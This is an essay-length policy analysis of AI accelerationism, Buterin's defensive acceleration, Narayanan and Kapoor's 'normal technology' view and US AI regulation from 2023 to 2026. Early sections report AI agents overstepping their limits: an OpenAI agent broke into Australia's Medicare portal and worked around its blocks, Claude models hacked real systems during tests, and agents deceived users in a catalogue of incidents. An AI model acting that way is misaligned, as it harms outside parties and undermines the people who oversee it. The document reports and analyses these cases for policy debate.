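| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
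| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its site | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office hears of it | 92 |
| 24 September | Albanese tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI told ITPro that it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts" (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*). A deadline of 15 days from discovery, which California sets for critical safety incidents, would have required OpenAI to notify the Australians by 27 August, two weeks sooner than it did. Only better monitoring inside the company could have shortened the 54 days before discovery.

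Market pressure did little here because Services Australia was not an OpenAI customer and had no business to withdraw. The law did little either. The agent had broken no current Australian law, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, and the police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

### Anthropic's incidents and the wider count

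Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* mentions the first announcement, which covered three organisations. In its September assessment, Anthropic said testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Part of the fault was therefore human, but Anthropic also judged the models' conduct misaligned because they discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

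Other developers' agents have misbehaved as well. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved some deception. The list can't show how common such behaviour is, since it includes only cases that somebody noticed and wrote up.

### The accelerationist reading

An accelerationist can find the same record reassuring. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact of the Medicare breach "relatively minor", and that OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the agent had read patient records. OpenAI found the breach by going back through billions of training and evaluation runs, and then published cases that embarrassed it. Nineteen cases are a tiny share of those runs. OpenAI says it has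 since cut models off from the live internet during training and evaluation and extended its monitoring.

The Australian government did not detect the intrusion. Its staff took a day and a half to notice OpenAI's email, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. Supporters of having officials license frontier models need to explain why those officials would be quicker.

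Much of this is fair, and it should make people cautious about what they ask of regulators. The small scale of the harm is less reassuring, because the agent was looking for statistics on a site that held statistics, and nothing in its conduct suggests that it would have stopped at a site full of patient records. The 19 cases are only those that OpenAI found and chose to publish, and its large review came after an outsider alerted the company to the Hugging Face attack.

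The Medicare case also counts against one part of Amodei's plan, the power to block a model's release. The agent was an internal model without the usual safeguards of a public product, so blocking its release would have made no difference. Prompt reporting would have helped, and so would a rule that companies test such agents in sealed environments, which is roughly what OpenAI now says it does.

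### Voluntary restraint and outside evaluators

The best evidence that companies can restrain themselves came in late September, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, following the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. Sam Altman told the journalist Alex Heath, whose report Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, that OpenAI had also paused Astra's training for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold. These decisions presumably hurt OpenAI a good deal while its rivals carried on. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, which is how one would hope such a process ends.

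OpenAI made these decisions during a scandal, while governments were demanding answers, so they don't show what it would do under less pressure. In September, OpenAI said the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026). Accelerationists who trust AI companies' judgment have to decide how to respond to such a warning.

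Two companies have also given outside evaluators access. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff access much like that of its own employees. It can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations publish independently, but they must let OpenAI remove confidential material and may be asked to delay publication. This access does more to close the information gap than a published safety policy would, because the evaluators can see evidence that the company did not select for the public.

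But the evaluators work by invitation, and nothing obliges a third company to invite them. An outside expert told Scientific American that some firms may have been less forthcoming than OpenAI. Incident reports are also voluntary. OpenAI says the field has no clear standard for reporting misalignment, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Tyler Johnston of the watchdog group the Midas Project told Fortune that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover these events.

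Australia plans to replace voluntary AI oversight with legal duties. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a dedicated regulator with the power to impose significant penalties. According to Head Topics, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including deadlines for reporting AI breaches and work on a criminal offence of failing to prevent them. Companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties. This protection may matter most, because the Medicare breach came to light through a search of billions of old runs, and a company that fears prosecution for whatever it finds has a reason not to search.

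## Positions between acceleration and restriction

Binding rules like those Australia plans are one response to AI agents that break into other people's systems. Another is to make those systems harder to break into, which requires no power over AI companies. Vitalik Buterin's programme of defensive acceleration, or d/acc, centres on this idea. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, propose a similar policy in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. All three accept part of the accelerationist case, including the view that putting AI under central control is dangerous.

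### Buterin's defensive acceleration

In *My Techno-Optimism* (2023), Buterin agrees with the accelerationists that delaying technology by even a decade would do enormous harm. He cites a life expectancy chart in which the world wars are brief dips in a century of improvement. But he doesn't think technology will develop in a good direction by itself. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and solar panels became cheap after engineers, companies and governments worked on them for decades because of climate change.

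He therefore sorts technologies by whether they make it easier to attack people or to protect them. His model is Switzerland, where mountains helped a loosely governed country survive among stronger neighbours. He calls the open Eurasian steppe, which had no such protection, the opposite of a well-governed utopia. Where attack is easy, he expects either a catastrophe or a protector who takes power and keeps it. He therefore thinks defensive technology should make people freer as well as safer.

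Effective altruists already used the term "differential technology development" for speeding up protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. Buterin adds that protection shouldn't depend on a central authority.

| Area | Threat | What Buterin would speed up |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Wars that cut supply lines | Solar power and batteries, satellite internet |
| Biological | Natural or engineered pandemics | Open-source vaccines, cleaner indoor air, early detection |
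| Cyber | Hacking, where people easily agree who the attacker is | Secure phones and browsers, cryptography, formal verification |
| Information | Scams and falsehoods, where people may not agree | Prediction markets, and fact-checks that users of opposing politics both approve |

The faster scientists can make a vaccine, the less reason a government has to restrict people's freedom during an epidemic.

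Buterin fears concentrated power as much as Verdon does. According to a Chinese proverb, the sky is high and the emperor is far away, so even a despot can't watch everybody. AI could remove that limit. OpenAI served over a hundred million customers with about 500 employees, and Buterin worries that similar tools would let a five-person board control a country. Robot soldiers would also never refuse an order. In nine polls in 2023, he asked whether people would rather see one body monopolise advanced AI for ten years or delay it by ten years for everyone. Most respondents chose delay in every poll. The polls were small and his followers aren't typical voters, but one might have expected an audience full of technology enthusiasts to be keener on speed.

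### AI-written security proofs as a test case

Formal verification covers every input to a program within stated limits, whereas testing tries only some. Someone writes down a property the program should have, such as never writing outside the memory reserved for it, and then produces a proof that a computer can check line by line. This used to be very slow, and verifying one small operating-system kernel, seL4, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem reported that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs for 123 open-source libraries, which are shared code that programmers build into their own software. In some cases Claude had to fix bugs first.

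These proofs pass Buterin's test easily. Users needn't trust Claude or Anthropic, since the checker would reject a faulty proof, and no authority has to approve anyone's software. An attacker gains little from a proof that a library is secure. The protection is narrow, though. A proof covers only the properties that somebody thought to write down, and it doesn't stop a clerk from giving a password to a fraudster. There are also millions of other libraries that these proofs don't cover.

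Claude is harder to classify than the proofs, because a model that can find bugs in order to fix them can also find bugs that nobody has fixed. Anthropic's models broke into real outside systems during tests in 2026.

### Who decides what counts as defensive?

Buterin admits that some technologies fall on both sides. He counts nuclear weapons as offensive and nuclear power as neutral, and argues that borderline cases don't refute the principle, just as arguments about taxation don't refute the idea of freedom. With AI, however, the most important case is borderline, because a general model can be used for both offense and defense.

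Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing, in which a fraudster tricks someone into giving up a password. The fraudster might ask a model to summarise social media profiles and then to write a persuasive email. Each request looks innocent, and the harmful plan exists only in the fraudster's program. Nobody could tell whether the model is defensive by inspecting it, so Narayanan and Kapoor would put the defences outside it, in email filters, browsers and staff training. Sorting technologies by whether they are defensive therefore works better for vaccines, filters and proofs than for the models that help to make them.

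An accelerationist can add that people often misjudge whether a technology favours attackers or defenders. Programs that automatically search software for weaknesses look like tools for attackers, and for years anyone could download them for free. Narayanan and Kapoor describe in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) how these programs became core tools of computer defence. Banning them for favouring attackers would have made computers less secure.

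That is a good argument against banning things based on how they look, but not against paying for protection. If ten foundations and three governments each fund what they think is defensive, some will waste their money, but nobody else has to follow them. Buterin has tried to spread such choices among more people. Gitcoin, a funding scheme he advised, used a method called quadratic funding, which rewards projects for having many donors more than for having rich ones. When some of the money went to Twitter influencers whom other users considered harmful, he proposed letting people pay to take money away from a project. Many people hated the idea. He concluded that groups find it much harder to agree on what is harmful than on what is good.

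Defensive accelerationism (d/acc) requires no central planner as long as its supporters only fund technologies. If they also want to forbid some, somebody must have the authority to do so, and the accelerationist objection to central control fully applies.

### Can defence keep up?

Buterin's historical examples all involve problems that people had years to notice. London, for example, cleaned its air after the deadly smog of 1952. But a superintelligence that turned against humans might not leave anyone to repair the damage. A related objection from AI safety advocates is that if superintelligence is only five years away, there isn't time to build all these defences, so somebody must also slow down the dangerous work. In his January 2025 sequel, *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin called this the most compelling objection he had heard.

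Buterin considers two measures and prefers liability, because it doesn't rely on guesses about where the technology is going. SB 1047, for example, a 2024 California bill, covered models that cost over $100 million to train, but within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a strong model for a reported $6 million. Buterin would hold users liable first, then companies that offer AI as a service, then developers, in proportion to how much control each keeps. He also suggests holding the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and then causes catastrophic harm.

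If an agent had used the Australian Medicare site to launch a much larger attack, Buterin's rule would have made Services Australia share liability for the damage, even though it was itself a victim. While that seems harsh, the agency could have repaired the weakness, and a law that punished only OpenAI would have given it no extra reason to look for it.

If liability proved too weak, Buterin would accept a mechanism for cutting the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. A component in industrial AI chips would let them run only if they received a signature each week from each of three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would unlock every chip, so no government could switch off its rivals' chips while keeping its own army's running. He would leave consumer hardware alone. David Krueger, by comparison, would have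 governments get rid of recent chips altogether.

Buterin distrusts central power, but his scheme would create a lot of it, since any of the three bodies could halt most large-scale AI by refusing to sign. A body could only halt everyone at once, which makes the power harder to abuse for gain, but a halt could still do harm if hospitals rely on those chips. The scheme would also miss chips already in use, so governments would have to start years before they needed it. Buterin calls both measures temporary, because what takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in about five years.

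### The e/acc reply

Buterin and Verdon debated these questions in March 2026 on the a16z crypto show's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*. *Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI's Power Monopoly?*, a summary on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, reports that Verdon called broad technological acceleration the best remedy for monopoly. He argued that nobody can dominate if everybody's AI improves, and that slowing parts of the field might only protect whoever is already ahead.

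Whether this works depends on how AI grows. Buterin told the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same. If an AI's growth rate rises as it gets stronger, a small lead widens. Suppose one AI has 90% of the leader's power. If both grow exponentially at the same rate, it will always have 90%. But if each AI's growth rate is proportional to its power, the follower will have only 47% of the leader's power when the leader has grown tenfold, and about 8% when the leader has grown a hundredfold.

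Verdon can repeat that rivals have always caught up so far, and this arithmetic ignores copying. Buterin doubts that copying is enough because of his experience with Ethereum. One program, Prysm, once ran more than 70% of the network's validating computers, and its share fell below 45% only because people campaigned for alternatives. Buterin offers d/acc to Verdon's followers as a more selective kind of e/acc. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, the physicist Nielsen (2023) thought Buterin's essay combined many ideas that people usually treat as opposed.

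### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, like electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy over decades, and they distinguish inventing a method from building products with it and from people slowly changing how they work. The first factory owners to install electric motors gained little. Large gains came nearly forty years after Edison's first power station, when owners had rebuilt their factories around production lines and retrained their workers.

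Safety concerns slow adoption further. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. Failures like this make hospitals more careful. The essay also cites a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that use made up only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

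Critics on both sides object to the word "normal". *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on Substack, concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about jobs in 2035, but argues that AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. The education writer Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, objects to giving that label to a technology she would rather refuse. Narayanan and Kapoor have said that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world.

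### Resilience

If AI spreads slowly, institutions have time to adapt, and Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to use that time to build resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover. They oppose what they call nonproliferation, meaning limits on who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences or bans on open-weight models. AI is harder to control than enriched uranium, which inspectors can track, because the methods for building it are public. In May 2026 they estimated that models available to everyone were at most a few months behind the best. A society that relied on keeping AI scarce would be badly exposed when those limits failed.

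They also reject calculations that weigh lives lost to delay against a percentage risk of extinction. Insurers can price car accidents because there have been millions of them, but no similar record exists for AI catastrophe, and experts' estimates differ by orders of magnitude. They would start with policies that help whoever is right, such as incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and early-warning systems. But they also cautiously favour open models, while admitting that these could make a superintelligence harder to control. Although they decline to name a probability, this preference depends on a judgment about one, since a person who thought uncontrolled superintelligence likely would never recommend open models.

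In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Thompson (2026) accepted their economics but not their view of the dangers. In their reply, they conceded that a criminal doesn't have to reorganise a company to use AI, so slow diffusion restrains defenders but not attackers. Suppose a hospital installs each security fix 60 days after its release. If criminals need 90 days to turn the published fix into an attack, the hospital is safe. If AI lets them do it in one day, the hospital is exposed for 59 days, even if AI also wrote the fix.

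Narayanan and Kapoor accept that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk. They want experts to deliberately attack these systems and report the weaknesses, and they think testing models before release could give defenders a few months' warning. This puts them closer to Dario Amodei, who wants compulsory tests, than their language about "extraordinary" intervention suggests. They also explain that governments neglect resilience because it needs laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few companies with one order.

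### How the forecast fared in 2026

The economic forecast held up fairly well. Census Bureau figures reported in December 2026 showed that about a quarter of American businesses used AI, four years after the release of ChatGPT. The essay's more specific predictions look weaker. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained humans at getting people to act against their own interests, because trained humans were already near the limit of what anyone can achieve at persuasion. In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor had said in advance that people often give to charity willingly, so the result doesn't strictly refute their prediction. But it undermines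 their reason for making it, since the champions evidently weren't near the limit.

They have also become more cautious about AI that improves itself. At a conference in Seoul in July, Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, said the framework was right "unless and until" something like self-improving AI broke the pattern. In November the two founded a research organisation, STABL, with Rishi Bommasani. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between open-ended work and tasks whose results are easy to check, such as mathematical proofs, where AI has advanced rapidly. In their first trials of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. METR estimated that month that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but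 its estimate concerned well-specified tasks, so both findings can be true. If the faster progress reaches open-ended research, the original forecast will need to be revised rather than just qualified.

The year's accidents raise a different problem for the 2025 essay, which held that AI's risks come mainly from deployment and less from development. It described a robot that breaks traffic laws because someone told it to fetch paperclips quickly, and predicted that such a robot would immediately be shut down and redesigned. OpenAI's agent behaved similarly when it worked around the Medicare site's blocks, but it did so before any release, and nobody shut it down at the time. A better-protected site might have kept the agent out, as Narayanan and Kapoor would hope. But they expect defenders to have decades to prepare because customers adopt products slowly, and this agent reached the site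 before it had any customers.

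## Accelerationist ideas in United States AI policy, 2023 to 2026

A president can restrict a few AI companies with one order, and the next president can revoke it just as quickly. The first American rules for frontier models lasted less than fifteen months. The dispute then moved to the states. By 2026 the administration, which had promised to free AI companies from regulation, was using some of its strongest powers against one of them.

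### Biden's order and its repeal

Joe Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two weeks after Andreessen published his manifesto. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence. Any company training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to inform the Commerce Department, report the results of its safety tests and explain how it protected the model from theft. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The order did not require companies to get permission before training or releasing a model.

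The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Donald Trump the same month and gave AI policy as one of their reasons. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In a later order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he called Biden's order an "attempt to paralyze this industry". But while Biden's order was in force, OpenAI released GPT-4o and its first reasoning models, and investment in AI grew rapidly.

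### California's two bills

In 2024 California came close to passing a much stricter law. SB 1047, by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage of $500 million or more. Andreessen Horowitz, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic Speaker of the House, opposed it. So did Y Combinator, whose president, Garry Tan, had adopted the e/acc label. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

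Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He mentioned the danger of curtailing innovation, but his main objection was that the bill covered models based only on their size and cost. He wrote that small, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that a law that excluded them could give the public a false sense of security. Accelerationists had wanted the bill to fail, but Newsom's main reason for vetoing it would justify regulating more models.

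Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which kept the disclosure duties and dropped most of the rest.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Models trained with over 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those earning over $500 million a year |
| Safety plan | Write one, follow it and take reasonable care to prevent disasters | Publish one and follow it |
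| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest penalty | For a first violation that causes harm, 10% of the cost of the computing used in training | $1 million per violation |

Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* (2026) calls SB 53 "very relaxed" because developers write their own safety standards and may amend them. It also reports an early dispute over the law, in which the campaign group PauseAI accused OpenAI in February 2026 of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3 Codex, without the safeguards its own published standards required, and asked California's attorney general to investigate. A disclosure law achieves little if companies can ignore the standards they set themselves. New York also passed a safety law for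 frontier models, and according to Vox's *The AI industry's civil war* (2026), Anthropic helped to write both states' laws.

### The ten-year ban on state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed, by one vote, a tax and spending bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version made states' federal broadband money depend on compliance. Many Republican governors and attorneys general objected, and so did Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

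The vote makes the opposition look more united than it was. Ted Cruz, who had championed the ban, voted to remove it after a compromise with Blackburn collapsed, and several other senators still wanted some kind of federal override. Still, the defeat did lasting harm to that idea. Joel Thayer, who runs a technology policy group in Washington, said in Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026) that people now call even narrow proposals "a gift to big tech" before anyone has discussed what they would do.

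Three weeks after the vote, Trump published his AI Action Plan and three executive orders to speed up data centre construction, promote exports of American AI and keep "woke AI" out of government. The plan suggested steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome rules, and it encouraged open-weight models, as Verdon and Andreessen wanted. It also called for research into how AI systems work internally and for government testing of frontier models for national-security risks, both of which AI safety advocates favour.

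### The order against state laws

On 11 December 2025 Trump tried to restrict state AI laws by executive order, after the Senate had refused to do so through legislation. The order says that American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" if the country is to win a race with its adversaries. It describes state rules as a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" that is hardest on start-ups. It also says that some states force developers to build ideological bias into their models, citing a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", meaning AI decisions that disadvantage protected groups.

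Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state laws, and states with laws on the list would lose some of their broadband money. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state laws, except those on child safety, data centres or the states' own use of AI.

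A president can't cancel a state law by signing an order. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, made this objection at every stage, as Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) recounts. By the end of November 2026 Congress had passed no law to override the states, and the order's results were modest:

- The Justice Department and xAI, Musk's AI company, both sued Colorado. The state replaced its law in May with a weaker one, based on notifying people, before any court had ruled. This was the administration's clearest success.
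- In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that would treat laws like Colorado's as overridden. Colorado had already repealed the law in question, as Sequeira (2026) notes in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.
- In August the Justice Department backed xAI against a Minnesota law that bans tools for making nude images of real people. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that the court refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI appealed.

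States meanwhile kept legislating. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 over the technology industry's objections. In September, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026), 26 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress for federal AI rules that would leave the states free to make their own.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The administration's dispute with the states was over how little government should interfere with AI companies, while its dispute with Anthropic was over how far a company may refuse the government. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon ruled out using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing people without a human decision. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop these limits. Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* lists the threatened consequences: cancelling the contract, compelling the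 company under the Defense Production Act, or declaring it a "supply chain risk". Biden had used the Defense Production Act to make companies report their safety tests.

Anthropic refused, and on 27 February 2026 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced the supply-chain label and said that no military contractor could do any business with the company, as the Council on Foreign Relations reported. The formal designation followed on 4 March. *The Pentagon Designated Anthropic as a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Sherry, 2026) reports that Anthropic read the designation as much narrower than Hegseth's announcement. Until then the government had used the label only against foreign companies such as Huawei. OpenAI soon agreed to supply the Pentagon for classified work.

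In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one, accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

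The designation should be indefensible on accelerationist principles. Verdon had asked in 2023 for a "separation of AI and state", and the designation punished an AI company for its terms of sale. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) judged that the company might lose billions of dollars in revenue, whereas California's safety law caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House and opposes licensing, had one of the harshest reactions, calling the move "attempted corporate murder", Axios' *Former Trump official* (2026) reported. He pointed out that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek had not received the label, so the government was treating an American company "in some ways worse than a foreign adversary", according to Gizmodo.

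Others blamed Anthropic. The Takshashila Institution's *The Non-Proliferation Trap* (2026) argues that the company had spent years saying frontier AI was too dangerous to spread freely, and that the Pentagon had merely concluded it was also too dangerous to leave under a private company's control. It is fair to warn that talk of danger can lead to government control, but Anthropic had asked for rules that would bind every developer, which a legislature could debate and a court could review. The podcaster Robert Wiblin notes that most people accepted the Pentagon's right to end the contract; the objection was to punishing the company for refusing.

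### Testing before release returns

In April 2026 Anthropic showed that its Mythos model could find and exploit serious weaknesses in software, and the administration's attitude to testing changed within weeks. Officials drafted an order asking companies to share their most capable models with the government up to 90 days before release. Trump called off the signing in May, shortly before the ceremony, because he thought the draft too burdensome. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases* that Musk and David Sacks, whom Trump had appointed as his AI adviser, had lobbied against it. On 2 June Trump signed a version that cut the period to 30 days.

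The order is voluntary and explicitly rules out compulsory licensing, but it is in some ways more intrusive than the Biden order that Trump had repealed. It asks companies for the models themselves, not just the test results Biden requested. It also has the National Security Agency set a classified threshold, while Biden's was public. Ball guessed that officials were hiding the threshold because they couldn't agree on anything better than Biden's 10^26 operations. He thought the order was a mistake because researchers would not know whether the rules covered their work, and he called it a "significant loss for the Sacks/accelerationist wing".

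By October the government still had not published the framework, which *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called a "de facto" licensing system. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* reports that a watchdog group sued to see the documents. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute had warned that officials could use such powers against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

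On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the government used a different power against Anthropic, an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Market Realist's *Why Was 'Fable 5' Banned?* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that officials had apparently learned of a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said the technique had exposed only minor, already known weaknesses that other public models could find, and that applying the same standard to everyone would halt all new frontier releases. Stan's *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that more than 100 cybersecurity experts asked the government to reverse the decision. Anthropic has since returned to the market, and it released successors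 to both models in November.

Also in June, Dario Amodei proposed letting the government block dangerous models, but only with outside testing and safeguards against political favouritism. The directive shows why those conditions matter. It is also a problem for opponents of all AI legislation, because the government took a model off the market without a licensing law, and no AI law set out the grounds or procedure for doing so.

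### Money, voters and the new Congress

Supporters of light regulation entered the 2026 elections with far more money than their opponents. Vox reported in March that accelerationists, including leading OpenAI investors, had put $100 million into Leading the Future, a political fund that backs candidates who would override state AI laws. Andreessen Horowitz was one of its main donors. Anthropic had given $20 million to a rival group, Public First Action, which favours regulation. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) describes a related online campaign in which industry insiders and political groups promoted posts accusing AI safety organisations of running a paid influence operation. Johnston is not neutral, since he leads a watchdog group that criticises AI companies, and he acknowledges that safety groups are also well funded.

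Public opinion was against the accelerationists throughout. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. The polls don't show support for any particular law, and people who think AI is moving too fast may be thinking of jobs or electricity bills. But they show little sign of the shift in opinion that Verdon set out to achieve.

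Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. They cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Voters also sided against data centres in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures on them. The newsletter Transformer, however, concluded that AI had decided few contests outside some local races, though the industry's campaign groups had done badly and those favouring safety rules had done well. Both accounts can be right, since people may care about AI and still vote for the party they would have chosen anyway.

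The most radical proposal was the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems that show listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The libertarian magazine Reason objected that the list of precursors would criminalize companies that sell today's AI. In November, Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

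A more likely starting point is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. It covers disclosure, outside audits and incident reports for developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described an early version that would have stopped states from regulating frontier development for three years. After the election, Trahan proposed overriding only state laws weaker than the federal one, and Obernolte had not agreed. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #191*, Anthropic had been circulating a weaker bill of its own.

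Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, opposed the three-year clause because "three years is a lifetime in AI", as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Land uses the same observation to argue that politics will always come too late, whereas Fiefia concludes that nobody should stop the governments that can act soonest.

Trump can still veto whatever Congress passes. Overriding him takes two thirds of each chamber, and the Democrats are 31 votes short in the House and 11 short in the Senate. Londoño (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, hopes this will push both sides towards a light federal law. They may equally pass nothing, in which case the states will keep writing the patchwork of rules that accelerationists most dislike.

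### How much did accelerationist ideas cause?

Accelerationists had unusually good access to the White House. Sacks, who had worked with Thiel at PayPal, became Trump's special adviser for AI and crypto. The December 2025 order mentioned the special adviser at six points, including the choice of which state laws to challenge. It also assigned Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser and Thiel's former chief of staff, to draft the federal law that would replace those state laws. Sriram Krishnan left Andreessen Horowitz to advise the White House on AI.

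Some of the movement's arguments also reached official speeches and texts. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that when a huge incumbent asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. This is Andreessen's argument about bootleggers. The December order also matches his 2023 essays in its concern for start-ups and its aim of American AI "dominance". But it contains nothing about lives lost to delay, and nothing resembling Verdon's physics or Land's belief that nobody can steer. Any accelerationist influence on the order was limited to ideas that business lobbyists would also have found useful.

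Business lobbyists were making much the same argument. Matt Schruers, who heads a trade group for technology companies, also argues that conflicting state rules weigh most on small firms. His group estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. Industries have long asked Congress to replace differing state rules with one national standard, and doing so does not require a philosophy such as accelerationism.

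The policy also predates the movement. In February 2019 Trump signed an order on maintaining American leadership in AI, and in 2020 his budget office told agencies to avoid rules that needlessly hampered AI. Verdon announced e/acc in 2022. A second Trump administration would probably have repealed Biden's order even without e/acc.

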